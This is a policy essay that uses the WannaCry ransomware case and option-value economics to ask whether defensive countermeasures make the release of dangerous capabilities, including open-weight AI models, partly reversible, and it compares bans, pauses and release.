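# Can defensive technology make the release of a dangerous capability partly reversible?

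## What it means to reverse a release

Some technologies are dangerous mainly because people can copy them. Once somebody posts a software exploit online (code that uses a flaw in a program to break into a computer), anyone can keep a copy. The same is true of an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and of a laboratory method printed in a biology journal. Developers and governments have some control over whether and when such a thing is released, but they can rarely recall it afterwards, which is a standard argument against releasing it. Defensive technology complicates that argument. A patch or a vaccine prevents some of the harm even though the dangerous thing stays in circulation, so a release that nobody can recall may still be partly reversible.

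### EternalBlue and the March patch

On 14 April 2017 a hacker group called the Shadow Brokers published a collection of tools from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, broke into computers running Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had already issued a fix, MS17-010, on 14 March, according to the chronology in Virus Bulletin (2018). On the day of the leak, Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) listed EternalBlue among the exploits that existing updates addressed.

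Four weeks later, on 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that used EternalBlue to spread. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, examined the damage to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Its *Investigation* (2017) reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled.

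Computers with the March update were safe from the exploit, as Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) told customers on the day of the attack. Every infected NHS organisation was running unpatched Windows or a version too old for normal support. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for two months. A minority ran Windows XP, and their owners had more reason to be unpatched, because Microsoft made the XP fix generally available only on the day of the attack.

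EternalBlue is still public, and WannaCry is still circulating. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* ranked WannaCry second among ransomware families and reported that 7.14% of the Kaspersky users attacked by ransomware had encountered it. The share was 5.87% in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics*. These figures count attacks and do not show how many succeeded. Attackers also exploit newer flaws after fixes become available. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had given federal agencies until 24 November to install fixes that already existed.

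### Recall, prevention and repair

When people talk about reversing a release, they can mean three different things.

Recall means getting the thing itself out of other people's hands. Nobody recalled EternalBlue, and it is hard to see how anyone could have.

Prevention means stopping a released capability from doing further harm, even though people still have it. The MS17-010 patch did this for each machine on which it was installed. A firewall could also prevent harm. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told the National Audit Office that managing internet-facing firewalls would have protected even the unpatched organisations.

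Repair means making good the harm already done. The patch could not do this, because installing it on a locked computer would not have unlocked it. In the NHS, repair meant restoring data and systems, paying for extra IT support and rebooking cancelled operations. The Department of Health did not know how much the disruption had cost.

On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher activated a "kill-switch" in WannaCry that immediately stopped the program from locking more devices anywhere. This was prevention rather than a recall, because the exploit stayed public and the devices that WannaCry had already locked stayed locked. The benefit depended on timing. Of the 34 trusts that lost access to devices, 29 were in two of the NHS's regions, the North and the Midlands and East. NHS England believes this is because the infection reached those regions early in the day, before the switch was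 activated.

Defence mostly prevents future harm. It cannot recall a released capability, and it repairs little of the harm already done. A release is therefore partly reversible only in the sense that countermeasures can prevent some of its future harm, though this takes resources. The share of expected harm that a countermeasure prevents in practice, r, ranges from 0 (useless) to 1 (complete protection).

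Because r measures protection in practice, it depends on how many people install a defence as well as how well the defence works. Suppose a patch protects perfectly, and the owners of 70 out of 100 equally exposed computers install it before an attack. Then r is about 0.7. It would be somewhat higher for a worm, because patched machines also stop passing the infection on. An average like this can also hide large differences between users. On the morning of 12 May, r was close to 1 for a Windows 7 user with automatic updates and close to 0 for a clinic running Windows XP behind an open firewall.

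### Terms

A capability is released when people its developer cannot control gain access to it. By that definition, EternalBlue's release began when the Shadow Brokers obtained it, and the April leak made it available to everyone else. A countermeasure is anything that reduces the harm from a released capability, such as a patch, a vaccine or a system that detects outbreaks early.

A ban is a prohibition with no planned end or review. A pause, or moratorium, ends or comes up for review at a set time or on set conditions. For example, a law that forbids anyone to publish a certain kind of AI model, with no planned end or review, is a ban. The same law would be a pause if it had a two-year limit or a clause lifting it once hospitals have a working defence.

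The offence-defence balance is how easily and reliably attackers can do harm compared with how hard it is for defenders to stop them. With one copy of the EternalBlue exploit, attackers could break into any unpatched Windows machine they could reach, while defenders had to update every one of those machines, which favoured the attackers. Where computers updated themselves, defenders had to do almost nothing, so the balance favoured them. The balance therefore depends on the attack and its targets, and a claim that "cyber" as a whole favours offence or defence needs careful qualification.

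Quasi-option value is the value of what one can learn, and still act on, by not taking an irreversible step now. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in environmental economics in 1974, as did Claude Henry. OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through the standard example of a forest that somebody could clear for farmland. The value of the crops is fairly certain, but the value of the forest is uncertain because it may hold important genetic information. By waiting, the owner can find out more and still clear the forest later if it holds nothing special. The OECD chapter treats clearing as irreversible to simplify the calculation, but acknowledges that in practice there are "many gradations of irreversibility". For example, a secondary forest might grow back and look much like the old one but have a different ecology. A release followed by a good patch is likewise partly reversible.

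### The argument in steps

The case for letting defence stand in for restraint goes roughly as follows.

1. If nobody can undo a step, and waiting would teach something about its effects, that is a reason to wait.
2. Countermeasures make a release less irreversible, because they remove part of the harm it would otherwise go on doing.
3. So better defence weakens the case for restraint.
4. It weakens the case for a ban more than the case for a pause.

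Premise 1 is mainly a matter of decision theory, so calculations of the value of waiting bear on it more than field evidence does. The premise holds only under certain conditions. The OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing if no further information can settle the question. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In the chapter's example, delaying climate policy avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but it also allows warming to continue. Delaying the release of a dangerous capability similarly forgoes whatever good the release would have done in the meantime.

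Most of the empirical evidence bears on premise 2. It covers how fast owners install patches, how long vaccines take to reach people, whether anyone can recall an organism built to spread itself, and what defenders accomplish before an AI capability becomes widely available (an interval that the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer). WannaCry supports the premise and also shows how a working fix can fall short when organisations don't install it. NHS Digital had sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling organisations to patch. Before the attack, it had also inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed, but it had no power to make a trust act on its findings.

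Step 3 follows from the first two premises only if the remaining harm is tolerable, which depends on how much harm there was to begin with. If a countermeasure removes 99% of the harm from something that would otherwise kill a billion people, ten million still die. Estimates of r therefore must be paired with estimates of the worst case. Evidence about attackers also matters, because a countermeasure that attackers can work around will have a lower r next year than it has today.

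Step 3 is about defence that already exists. Defence expected in two years has the opposite effect for now, because it is a reason to hold the capability back until a release would do less damage. This is the main support for step 4, since a pause can end when the countermeasure is ready, whereas a ban, as defined here, includes no provision for checking whether it is. Step 4 assumes that somebody will review the pause and act on the findings, rather than let it lapse into a release despite evidence against it. The record of past moratoria is the relevant evidence on whether that assumption holds.

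### Where the idea came from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an early version of the idea "differential technological development". The policy is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. Bostrom doubted that bans could be relied on, because preventing the development of a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible and hardly any ban is watertight. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but for a machine that copies itself in the wild "even a single breach could be terminal". He thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

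Bostrom considers a laboratory that has just built an "assembler", a hypothetical device able to construct almost anything atom by atom, at a time when destructive self-copying machines are much easier to make than any defence against them. Bostrom proposed stopping the technology from spreading until reliable countermeasures were in place. The regulation need not be a ban, Bostrom wrote, but it would have to limit the uses of assemblers temporarily and effectively. In the terms used above, this is a pause with a defensive condition for ending it. Bostrom was even prepared to see it enforced by a pre-emptive strike on a country that refused to join.

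*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a proposal for innovation policy. Its model was clean energy, where the timing of low-emission technologies affects how much harm older technologies do.

A year later Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a more political form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin called this version d/acc, for defensive acceleration, and credited the older idea as its root. The "d" also stands for decentralisation, democracy and differential. Buterin argued that a society has less need to coerce people where defence is easy. Faster vaccines leave less reason to go after superspreaders, and a more secure internet leaves less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. This is close to step 3, with liberty added as a motive. Buterin did not claim that the argument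 holds everywhere, and noted that nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armour.

The objection that Buterin, a leading advocate of defence, found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that building defences would be fine given fifty years, but strong AI may be only a few years off, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous part. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin accepted much of this argument. The essay's preferred remedy is legal liability, but if that proved too weak, Buterin would support a capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One version would put a chip in industrial AI hardware so that the hardware could run only if three international bodies provided new signatures each week. Buterin also held that strategies of slowing down "cannot work forever", which counts against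 a ban.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful division of what defenders can do. It traces harm from AI through five stages: development of a capability, its spread, dangerous use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation, as the paper defines it, takes the first two as given and addresses the other three. Society can avoid the dangerous use, for instance by threatening punishment; defend, so that the use does not cause the initial harm; or remedy, by limiting the wider impact. Because adaptation takes the spread as given, none of these responses recalls the capability. In the WannaCry case, the patch was defence and hospital staff's switch to pen and paper was remedy. Remedy includes more than repair, since it also covers measures such as a hospital's backup power, which engineers install before anything goes wrong to prevent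 a loss.

Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation because developers become harder to control as costs fall. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. But they do not expect society to adapt quickly by default. Measures against smoking took decades to arrive after people understood the danger. Some harm may also become permanent if left unchecked even briefly. Their example is a labour market shock that sets off instability much harder to deal with than the initial job losses.

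## Calculating how defence changes the value of waiting

The case for restraint starts from the premise that an irreversible step is worth delaying if waiting would reveal something about its effects. A simple calculation shows where that premise comes from and how much a countermeasure weakens it.

Suppose a developer has built a capability, and there are two periods, now and later. Releasing the capability now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period and 50 in the second. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case its release also does 500 of damage in the second period. By the start of the second period, everyone knows whether it is harmful. The numbers are illustrative, and the units could be millions of pounds or anything else that can be sensibly added up.

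With no defence, the three policies compare like this:

- Release now is worth 10 + 50 − 0.2 × 500 = −40.
- A ban is worth 0, since nothing good or bad happens.
- A pause gives up the first 10. If the capability turns out to be harmless, the developer releases it and gains 50. If it turns out to be harmful, the developer keeps it back and gains nothing. The pause is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40.

### Where the value of waiting comes from

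The pause is worth 40 only because the developer can learn which of the two cases holds and act differently in each. Without that chance to learn, the developer would have to decide based on the average value of a release in the second period, which is 50 − 100 = −50. The best plan would then be never to release, and waiting would be worth 0, the same as a ban.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year established the general result. The standard example is again wild land, which its owner can develop now, develop later or leave alone. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a clear version of the proof, which goes roughly as follows.

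1. If the owner develops the land now, there is nothing left to decide. Later information can't change what development is worth.
2. If the owner waits and learns nothing, the owner has to make one choice for every possible case, and gets the best average result.
3. If the owner waits and does learn, the owner can pick the best choice in each case, and gets the average of the best results.
4. The average of the best results is never lower than the best average result. (Mathematicians know this as an instance of Jensen's inequality.)

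So the prospect of learning can raise the value of waiting but not the value of acting now. The increase is the quasi-option value, which is 40 − 0 = 40 in the example. The result holds even if the owner cares only about the average outcome and doesn't dislike risk.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a partly hypothetical case. Botanists had found a wild perennial relative of corn in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico that might lead to a useful crop. Under the paper's assumed figures, the expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. Even with this large gap, the chance to learn more was worth $0.328 billion. Developing at once made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

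Arrow and Fisher thought an irreversible action could still be worth taking. They wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way" (quoted in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value*, 1985).

### Two measures of option value

Economists use "option value" for two quantities, and confusing them can lead to wrong conclusions about releases. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes them in a two-period model like the one above.

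The quasi-option value is how much learning adds to the value of waiting. Its definition assumes that we wait, so it doesn't show whether waiting is a good idea.

The Dixit-Pindyck option value, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment, is the most one can get when waiting and learning are allowed, minus the most one can get from a now-or-never choice. If it is positive, one should wait. If it is zero, one should follow the ordinary rule of going ahead if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs.

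Traeger also uses a third quantity, the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later even if one learns nothing in the meantime. The full rule is to act now only if the net present value of acting (its expected value compared with never acting) exceeds the quasi-option value plus the simple option value.

In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0 with equal probability. Doing it now has a net present value of 1. Waiting to see which payoff applies is worth 1.5 times the discount factor, which is the weight given to a benefit that arrives one period later. The quasi-option value is positive for any positive discount factor, but waiting is better only if the discount factor is above two thirds, so a less patient investor should go ahead without the information.

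Leaving discounting out of the release example slightly favours the pause. With no defence, both option values are 40, so the distinction between them matters only once a countermeasure makes release attractive.

### Adding a countermeasure

Now suppose that, if the capability proves harmful, defenders can spend 10 to remove a share r of the damage. The total loss, L, is then 500(1 − r) + 10, and release now is worth 60 − 0.2L.

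| | No defence | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining loss, L | 500 | 260 | 110 | 60 |
| Release now | −40 | 8 | 38 | 48 |
| Pause that holds | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quasi-option value | 40 | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| Simple option value | 0 | 0 | 28 | 38 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 40 | 32 | 2 | 0 |

The pause is worth 40 in every column because a pause that holds keeps a harmful capability from getting out, so nobody needs the countermeasure. (Above r = 0.92 this changes. L is then below 50, and even a capability that everyone knows to be harmful would be worth releasing.)

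Release becomes better than the pause when L falls below 100, which happens at r = 0.82. A defence that removes half the harm, or even four fifths of it, makes release far less bad but doesn't change which policy is best.

At r = 0.9 the quasi-option value is still 2, but releasing now is worth 8 more than pausing. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 0 and release has a positive expected value, so the right decision is to release. A policymaker who waited because waiting has option value would make the wrong choice.

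Investment theory offers another way to see the same threshold. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) considers a firm that can buy equipment now or later and can resell it at a loss. The firm has a reason to wait because buying now gives up the chance to buy later with better information, which works like a call option (a right to buy at a set price). It also has a reason to go ahead because buying now gives it the chance to resell, which works like a put option (a right to sell at a set price).

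A countermeasure acts as the put. Its value is the expected damage it prevents minus its cost, which is 0.2 × (500r − 10), or 100r − 2. The call is the pause, worth 40, which the developer gives up by releasing. Release without any defence is worth −40. Release with the countermeasure is therefore the best choice when −40 + (100r − 2) is greater than 40, which again means r must be above 0.82.

Abel and colleagues point out that irreversibility makes waiting worthwhile only if there is also a chance to invest later. If a developer expects a rival to release the same capability next month whatever happens, it may gain little by waiting, however irreversible the release would be.

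The comparison with a resale price has an important weakness, though, because a resale price limits the firm's losses and most countermeasures don't limit the harm in the same way. Once conditions are bad enough that the firm would sell, making them worse doesn't affect its original decision, because it would get the same price anyway. Most countermeasures remove only a share of the harm, so the remainder grows as the total harm grows.

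In investment models, too, partial reversibility can have less effect than one might expect. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, model a firm that can open and close a project as often as it likes and recovers some fraction of its outlay at each closure. In their numerical example, the firm opens when the price of its product reaches 0.010 if it recovers everything, and 0.012 if it recovers 98%. In a comparison of sample cases, the opening price was imperceptibly higher with no recovery than with 50% recovery. These figures don't carry over to a two-period problem, because the firm faces new uncertainty forever. But the general pattern is similar to the one in the table, where the choice between release and a pause stays the same from r = 0 to r = 0.82.

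The example also overstates the value of defence by assuming that defenders can wait to spend the 10 until they know they need it. Vaccine factories and detection systems often have to be paid for in advance. If release requires spending the 10 whether or not the capability proves harmful, release is better than the pause only when r is above 0.9.

### Why a ban needs a further argument

If a pause takes no resources to run and is certain to hold, it can never be worse than a ban. Whatever the review finds, the people in charge can still refuse to release the capability, which has the same effect as a ban. They will release it only if that looks better than refusing. This holds for any probabilities and any amount of harm, so extreme danger alone does not justify choosing a ban over such a pause.

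Real pauses might not hold, however. Let q be the lapse probability, the chance that the pause ends in release even though the capability has proved harmful, perhaps because the reviewers give in to political pressure. In that case the release brings 50 and costs L. The pause is then worth

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × q × (50 − L) = 40 − 0.2q(L − 50).

A ban that never lapses is still worth 0. It beats the pause when q is greater than 200/(L − 50).

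- With no defence, that is above q = 0.44.
- At r = 0.5, it is above q = 0.95.
- At r = 0.8 or higher, the ban never beats the pause, even if the pause is certain to lapse.

This supports the claim that defence weakens the case for a ban more than the case for a pause. At r = 0.8, a reliable pause is still slightly better than release, by 40 to 38, while the ban is much worse than either.

At r = 0.5, immediate release is worth 8, so a ban is not the best policy even when it beats the pause. Once q rises past 0.76, the pause is worth less than 8 and release becomes the best policy. A ban is the best of the three only if release has a negative value, which in this example means r is below 0.42. The lapse probability must also be above a threshold that is 0.44 with no defence and rises to 0.8 as r approaches 0.42.

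An unreliable pause therefore strengthens the case for release as well as the case for a ban. Someone who expects a pause to fail has less reason to give up the early benefits for it. If q is 0.5, release becomes better than the pause at r = 0.72 instead of 0.82.

The comparison also favours the ban by assuming that nobody will ever break or repeal it. If a ban instead has a 20% chance of ending in release, whether or not the capability is harmful, its value with no defence is −10. The pause's lapse probability must then exceed about 0.56, rather than 0.44, for the ban to be better. The choice depends on how much more reliable the ban is than the pause, which could be hard to establish in advance.

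Defenders can also use a pause to reduce the harm that would follow if it lapsed. A pause with a 50% chance of lapsing is worth 19 if the available defence stays at r = 0.5. If defenders raise r to 0.9 before the review, the pause is worth 39, almost as much as one that is certain to hold.

### When the harm is larger

If the damage rises from 500 to 5,000 and the defence stays at 90%, the remaining loss is 5,000 × 0.1 + 10 = 510, almost the same as the original loss with no defence. Releasing now is worth −42, and there is again a case for the ban, which beats the pause once the lapse probability exceeds about 0.43.

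Release beats a reliable pause only if the remaining loss is under 100, however large the original damage. That requires an r above 0.982 if the damage is 5,000, and above 0.998 if it is 50,000. It would be difficult to test a countermeasure well enough to distinguish those values from 0.95.

The probability of harm matters as well as its size. If the damage is 5,000 but its probability is only 2%, the expected damage is 100, as in the original case. Release then becomes better than a reliable pause at r = 0.89, compared with 0.82 originally. A larger worst case therefore makes the demands on defence extreme only when its probability does not shrink to match.

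### How much does waiting teach?

The calculations so far assume that everyone learns the truth by the second period. If a pause instead reveals the truth with probability k and otherwise provides no information, a reliable pause is still better than release when k is above 0.2, with r = 0.5. With r = 0.8, k has to be above 0.83. As defence improves, a pause has to be more informative to be worthwhile, because a mistaken release does less harm.

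There is also a technical dispute about how general the Arrow-Fisher-Henry result is. Epstein (1980) shows in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that better information always favours waiting when the choice is all or nothing and one option is irreversible. The result can fail when people choose how much to do.

In one of Epstein's examples, a person spreads their wealth over three periods without yet knowing what return their savings will earn between the second and the third. Spending is irreversible, so the prospect of better information gives the person a reason to save more and keep their options open. It also gives them a reason to spend more today, because somebody who expects to decide well later has less need to worry about the future. In Epstein's model, the first effect is stronger, and saving increases, if relative risk aversion (a standard measure of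 how much people dislike proportional gambles) is below 1. Saving falls if it is above 1.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the preference for waiting holds more widely than Epstein concluded. Epstein's test is a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't prove that the preference is absent. They consider the real exceptions somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, which occurs when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

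The dispute probably matters less for this kind of release than for savings. Publishing something that anyone can copy is close to an all-or-nothing choice, because one public copy is enough for it to spread. Epstein's doubts apply more to choices of degree, such as how many vetted users a developer should admit while keeping control.

A more serious difficulty is that people may be able to learn about a capability only by releasing it. *Quasi-Option Value* distinguishes independent learning, in which information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, from dependent learning, in which development produces the information. The paper partly replies to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had argued that dependent learning changes Arrow and Fisher's conclusions. Fisher and Hanemann agree, because the case for some development is stronger if only development can produce the information.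 Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting.

In the worked example, dependent learning lowers the value of r at which release becomes the best policy from 0.82 to 0.42. This is because a pause that yields no information either delays a release that was worth making, at a loss of 10, or becomes a ban.

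Fisher and Hanemann think that independent learning is often the more relevant case for the environment. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a plant without clearing its habitat. They add that even where learning does depend on development, the amount needed matters, since a few exploratory wells may be enough.

Both points apply to dangerous capabilities, though the second is less comforting. A developer can learn a lot from controlled tests without releasing anything. But some harms depend on what millions of strangers would do with a capability, and a controlled test may miss them. A company can drill one well without committing to the whole field, but publishing a single copy of an exploit may amount to releasing it everywhere. The case for learning by release is therefore strongest when developers can stage access and withdraw it, but access they can withdraw isn't a release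 in the sense that matters here.

### When delay does permanent damage too

The pause in the example loses 10 and leaves the later benefit of 50 unchanged. Actual delays can lose more than that. If a withheld tool would have helped doctors find treatments, some patients will die during the pause, and releasing the tool later can't reverse those deaths.

Environmental economists have faced the same problem with pollution. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr study a pollutant that builds up over time. When uncertainty about the stock of pollution is small, they find no simple rule in favour of caution, because lasting environmental damage is a reason to act early, while unrecoverable spending on cleaner equipment is a reason to wait. When that uncertainty is large enough, they find that society should cut emissions immediately.

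*Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* finds that environmental irreversibility outweighs investment irreversibility in most of the cases it examines. The option value of a precautionary policy is about half its opportunity cost. This is evidence that option value can be large, but climate data cannot show which irreversibility would outweigh the other for an AI model or a laboratory method.

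Suppose that, in the worked example, pausing permanently reduces the later benefit from 50 to 30. A reliable pause is then worth 24, and release overtakes it at r = 0.66. Advocates of release and of a pause can each truthfully claim that the other side's mistake would be irreversible, so they have to compare the sizes of the two losses.

### Harms that leave nobody to learn

All these calculations assume that somebody is still around in the second period to use what they have learned. That assumption fails for a release that could cause human extinction, or a collapse so severe that nobody could organise a response.

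A countermeasure is only useful if people survive long enough to deploy it. Suppose a defence would normally remove 90% of the harm, but in one in five harmful cases the damage happens too fast for anyone to use it. Even if the damage in those cases is still only 500, release is worth about 30 instead of 48, and a reliable pause is the better choice again. For an extinction, 500 would be far too low, because the loss would include everything people would have done in all later periods.

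Even when the possible harm is extinction, its probability matters, and advocates of restraint need some evidence about it. A rule that any chance of extinction outweighs any benefit would forbid nearly everything, including many countermeasures, because somebody can always describe an unlikely way for a new technology to lead to disaster.

That evidence has to come from study before the release. Dependent learning cannot provide it, because a release that proved the danger would leave nobody alive to learn from it. For the same reason, a long run of releases without a catastrophe would be weaker reassurance than it looks, since nobody would have survived to record a catastrophe.

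## Testing whether a countermeasure would hold

The calculations so far assumed a value for r, the share of harm removed. In practice, someone has to estimate it, often for a countermeasure that nobody has yet used against a real attack. Seven questions can help, and they are best asked in this order because a bad enough answer to an early one makes the later ones irrelevant.

1. Does the defence exist? A tested patch exists, while a research programme that might produce one doesn't count yet.
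2. Does it arrive before the harm?
3. Whom does it reach?
4. How well does it work for the people who have it?
5. Can attackers adapt to it?
6. What does it cost, including upkeep and inconvenience?
7. Does building it also help attackers?

Multiplying the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 gives r. Suppose a countermeasure has a 70% chance of arriving in time, reaches 60% of the people at risk, and prevents 90% of the harm to those people. Then r is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.378, so the countermeasure removes about 38% of the harm on average. In the release example above, that makes immediate release worth about −4, which is worse than a ban, even though the countermeasure prevents 90% of the harm to the people it reaches.

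Making the defence more than 90% effective would do little here. If it worked perfectly for everyone who had it, r would rise to 0.42, whereas extending the 90% version to nine people in ten would raise r to 0.57. For r to reach 0.82, the point at which release overtook a reliable pause, all three factors would have to be about 94%.

The product is an average of two possible outcomes. The defence removes 54% of the harm if it arrives in time and none if it arrives late. The calculation also assumes that unprotected people face average risk. If the unprotected 40% would have suffered 60% of the harm, r falls to 0.25.

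The defence's efficacy falls over time as attackers adapt. If they learn to defeat it in half the cases where it would have worked, r drops from 0.38 to 0.19. Building the defence may also help attackers. If it makes attacks 20% more damaging, the remaining harm is 1.2 × 0.62, or about 75% of the original, and the net r is about 0.25. If it made attacks more than roughly 61% more damaging, the defence would do more harm than good. Cost doesn't change r, but it adds to the total loss, as the 10 did in the earlier example.

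### Why software is easier to fix than biology

Much of the theory behind these questions comes from a dispute about publishing AI research. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders need to see a weakness to fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether those arguments also apply outside software.

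They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, and whether attackers can use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Ready-made exploit code adds novices to this group.

They ask whether defenders already knew about the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether an effective solution is possible, and how hard that solution would be to spread.

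Software does well on most of these criteria. A developer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully fixes the flaw, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw on their own, so keeping it secret helps less.

Countermeasures look less promising in other fields. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and the paper gives HIV as an example. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system in each building. With nuclear weapons, knowledge helps almost only the attacker, since centrifuge blueprints don't help anyone build better bunkers.

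AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, though they leave out the other benefits of open research.

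They also reject the popular excuse that somebody else will soon publish anyway. In their view, a researcher should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. That advice is better suited to a field that can coordinate than to a lone developer with a determined rival.

Having a better model than the attackers may not be enough for defenders to counter a threat. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that somebody designed with a weaker one.

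The main weakness in the software half of the argument is its optimism about installation, as the WannaCry infections showed.

### What happens when both sides invest more

A tenfold increase in spending might make a failing defence work or a working one fail. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* using a simple model of zero-days, software flaws that attackers find before defenders do.

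Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The attacker can then expect to hold A × (N − D)/N zero-days, or flaws the defender has not fixed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. Extra investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

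Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later, the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can fill them. They give four conditions that together produce it:

- A full defence at any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
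- At some lower level of investment, there are gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it gets through anywhere, and nothing if it fails everywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they were dense enough to block every missile. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, then on average one missile gets through when each side fires ten, and ten get through when each side fires a hundred, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker. Drone swarms are a less clear case, because defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

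The software result depends on two assumptions that recent work questions. One is that nobody adds new flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models systems in which new flaws keep appearing and repair teams have limited capacity, and its results suggest that faster discovery alone is not enough. In the *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) model, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. An AI tool that finds thousands of flaws may therefore barely improve r if nobody has time to fix them.

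The other assumption is that the two sides search independently. Suppose each finds five out of ten flaws. The attacker has no zero-days if both sides found the same five, but has five, twice as many as the model predicts, if there is no overlap. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites evidence that attackers and defenders look for different flaws with different techniques, which would make defensive discovery less useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might instead lead both sides to the same flaws.

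Even if the model is right, only defenders who invest benefit. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that many firms don't. These "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks. Such firms have often escaped attack because skilled criminals were scarce, and AI weakens that protection by doing some of the criminals' work. For these firms, the third question matters much more than the fourth.

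### Society as the defender

A released AI model can affect everyone, so *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) treats society as a whole as the defender, rather than a single army or company. It lists six factors that shape whether a model mostly threatens or protects society: its raw capability, who can access it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the political and social setting.

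Their main example is disinformation. A model with deep medical knowledge can write false health advice that convinces even professionals, and it can help spot subtle errors in such advice. If anyone can modify the model, attackers can remove its filters and defenders can retrain it to recognise new tactics, so restricting access limits both uses.

Corsi and colleagues think that offence often has a natural advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting against every possible use of it. They acknowledge that their six elements still need measurable indicators. For now, the list can be used to check whether an estimate of r has left something out, but not to produce the estimate.

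In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues propose indicators that could fill part of the gap, including patch adoption rates, the number of security professionals and the size of medical stockpiles. They tried the framework on Australia and found areas to improve, such as stockpiling, but without a baseline they couldn't say whether the country's overall resilience was adequate.

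### Adaptation, cost and help to attackers

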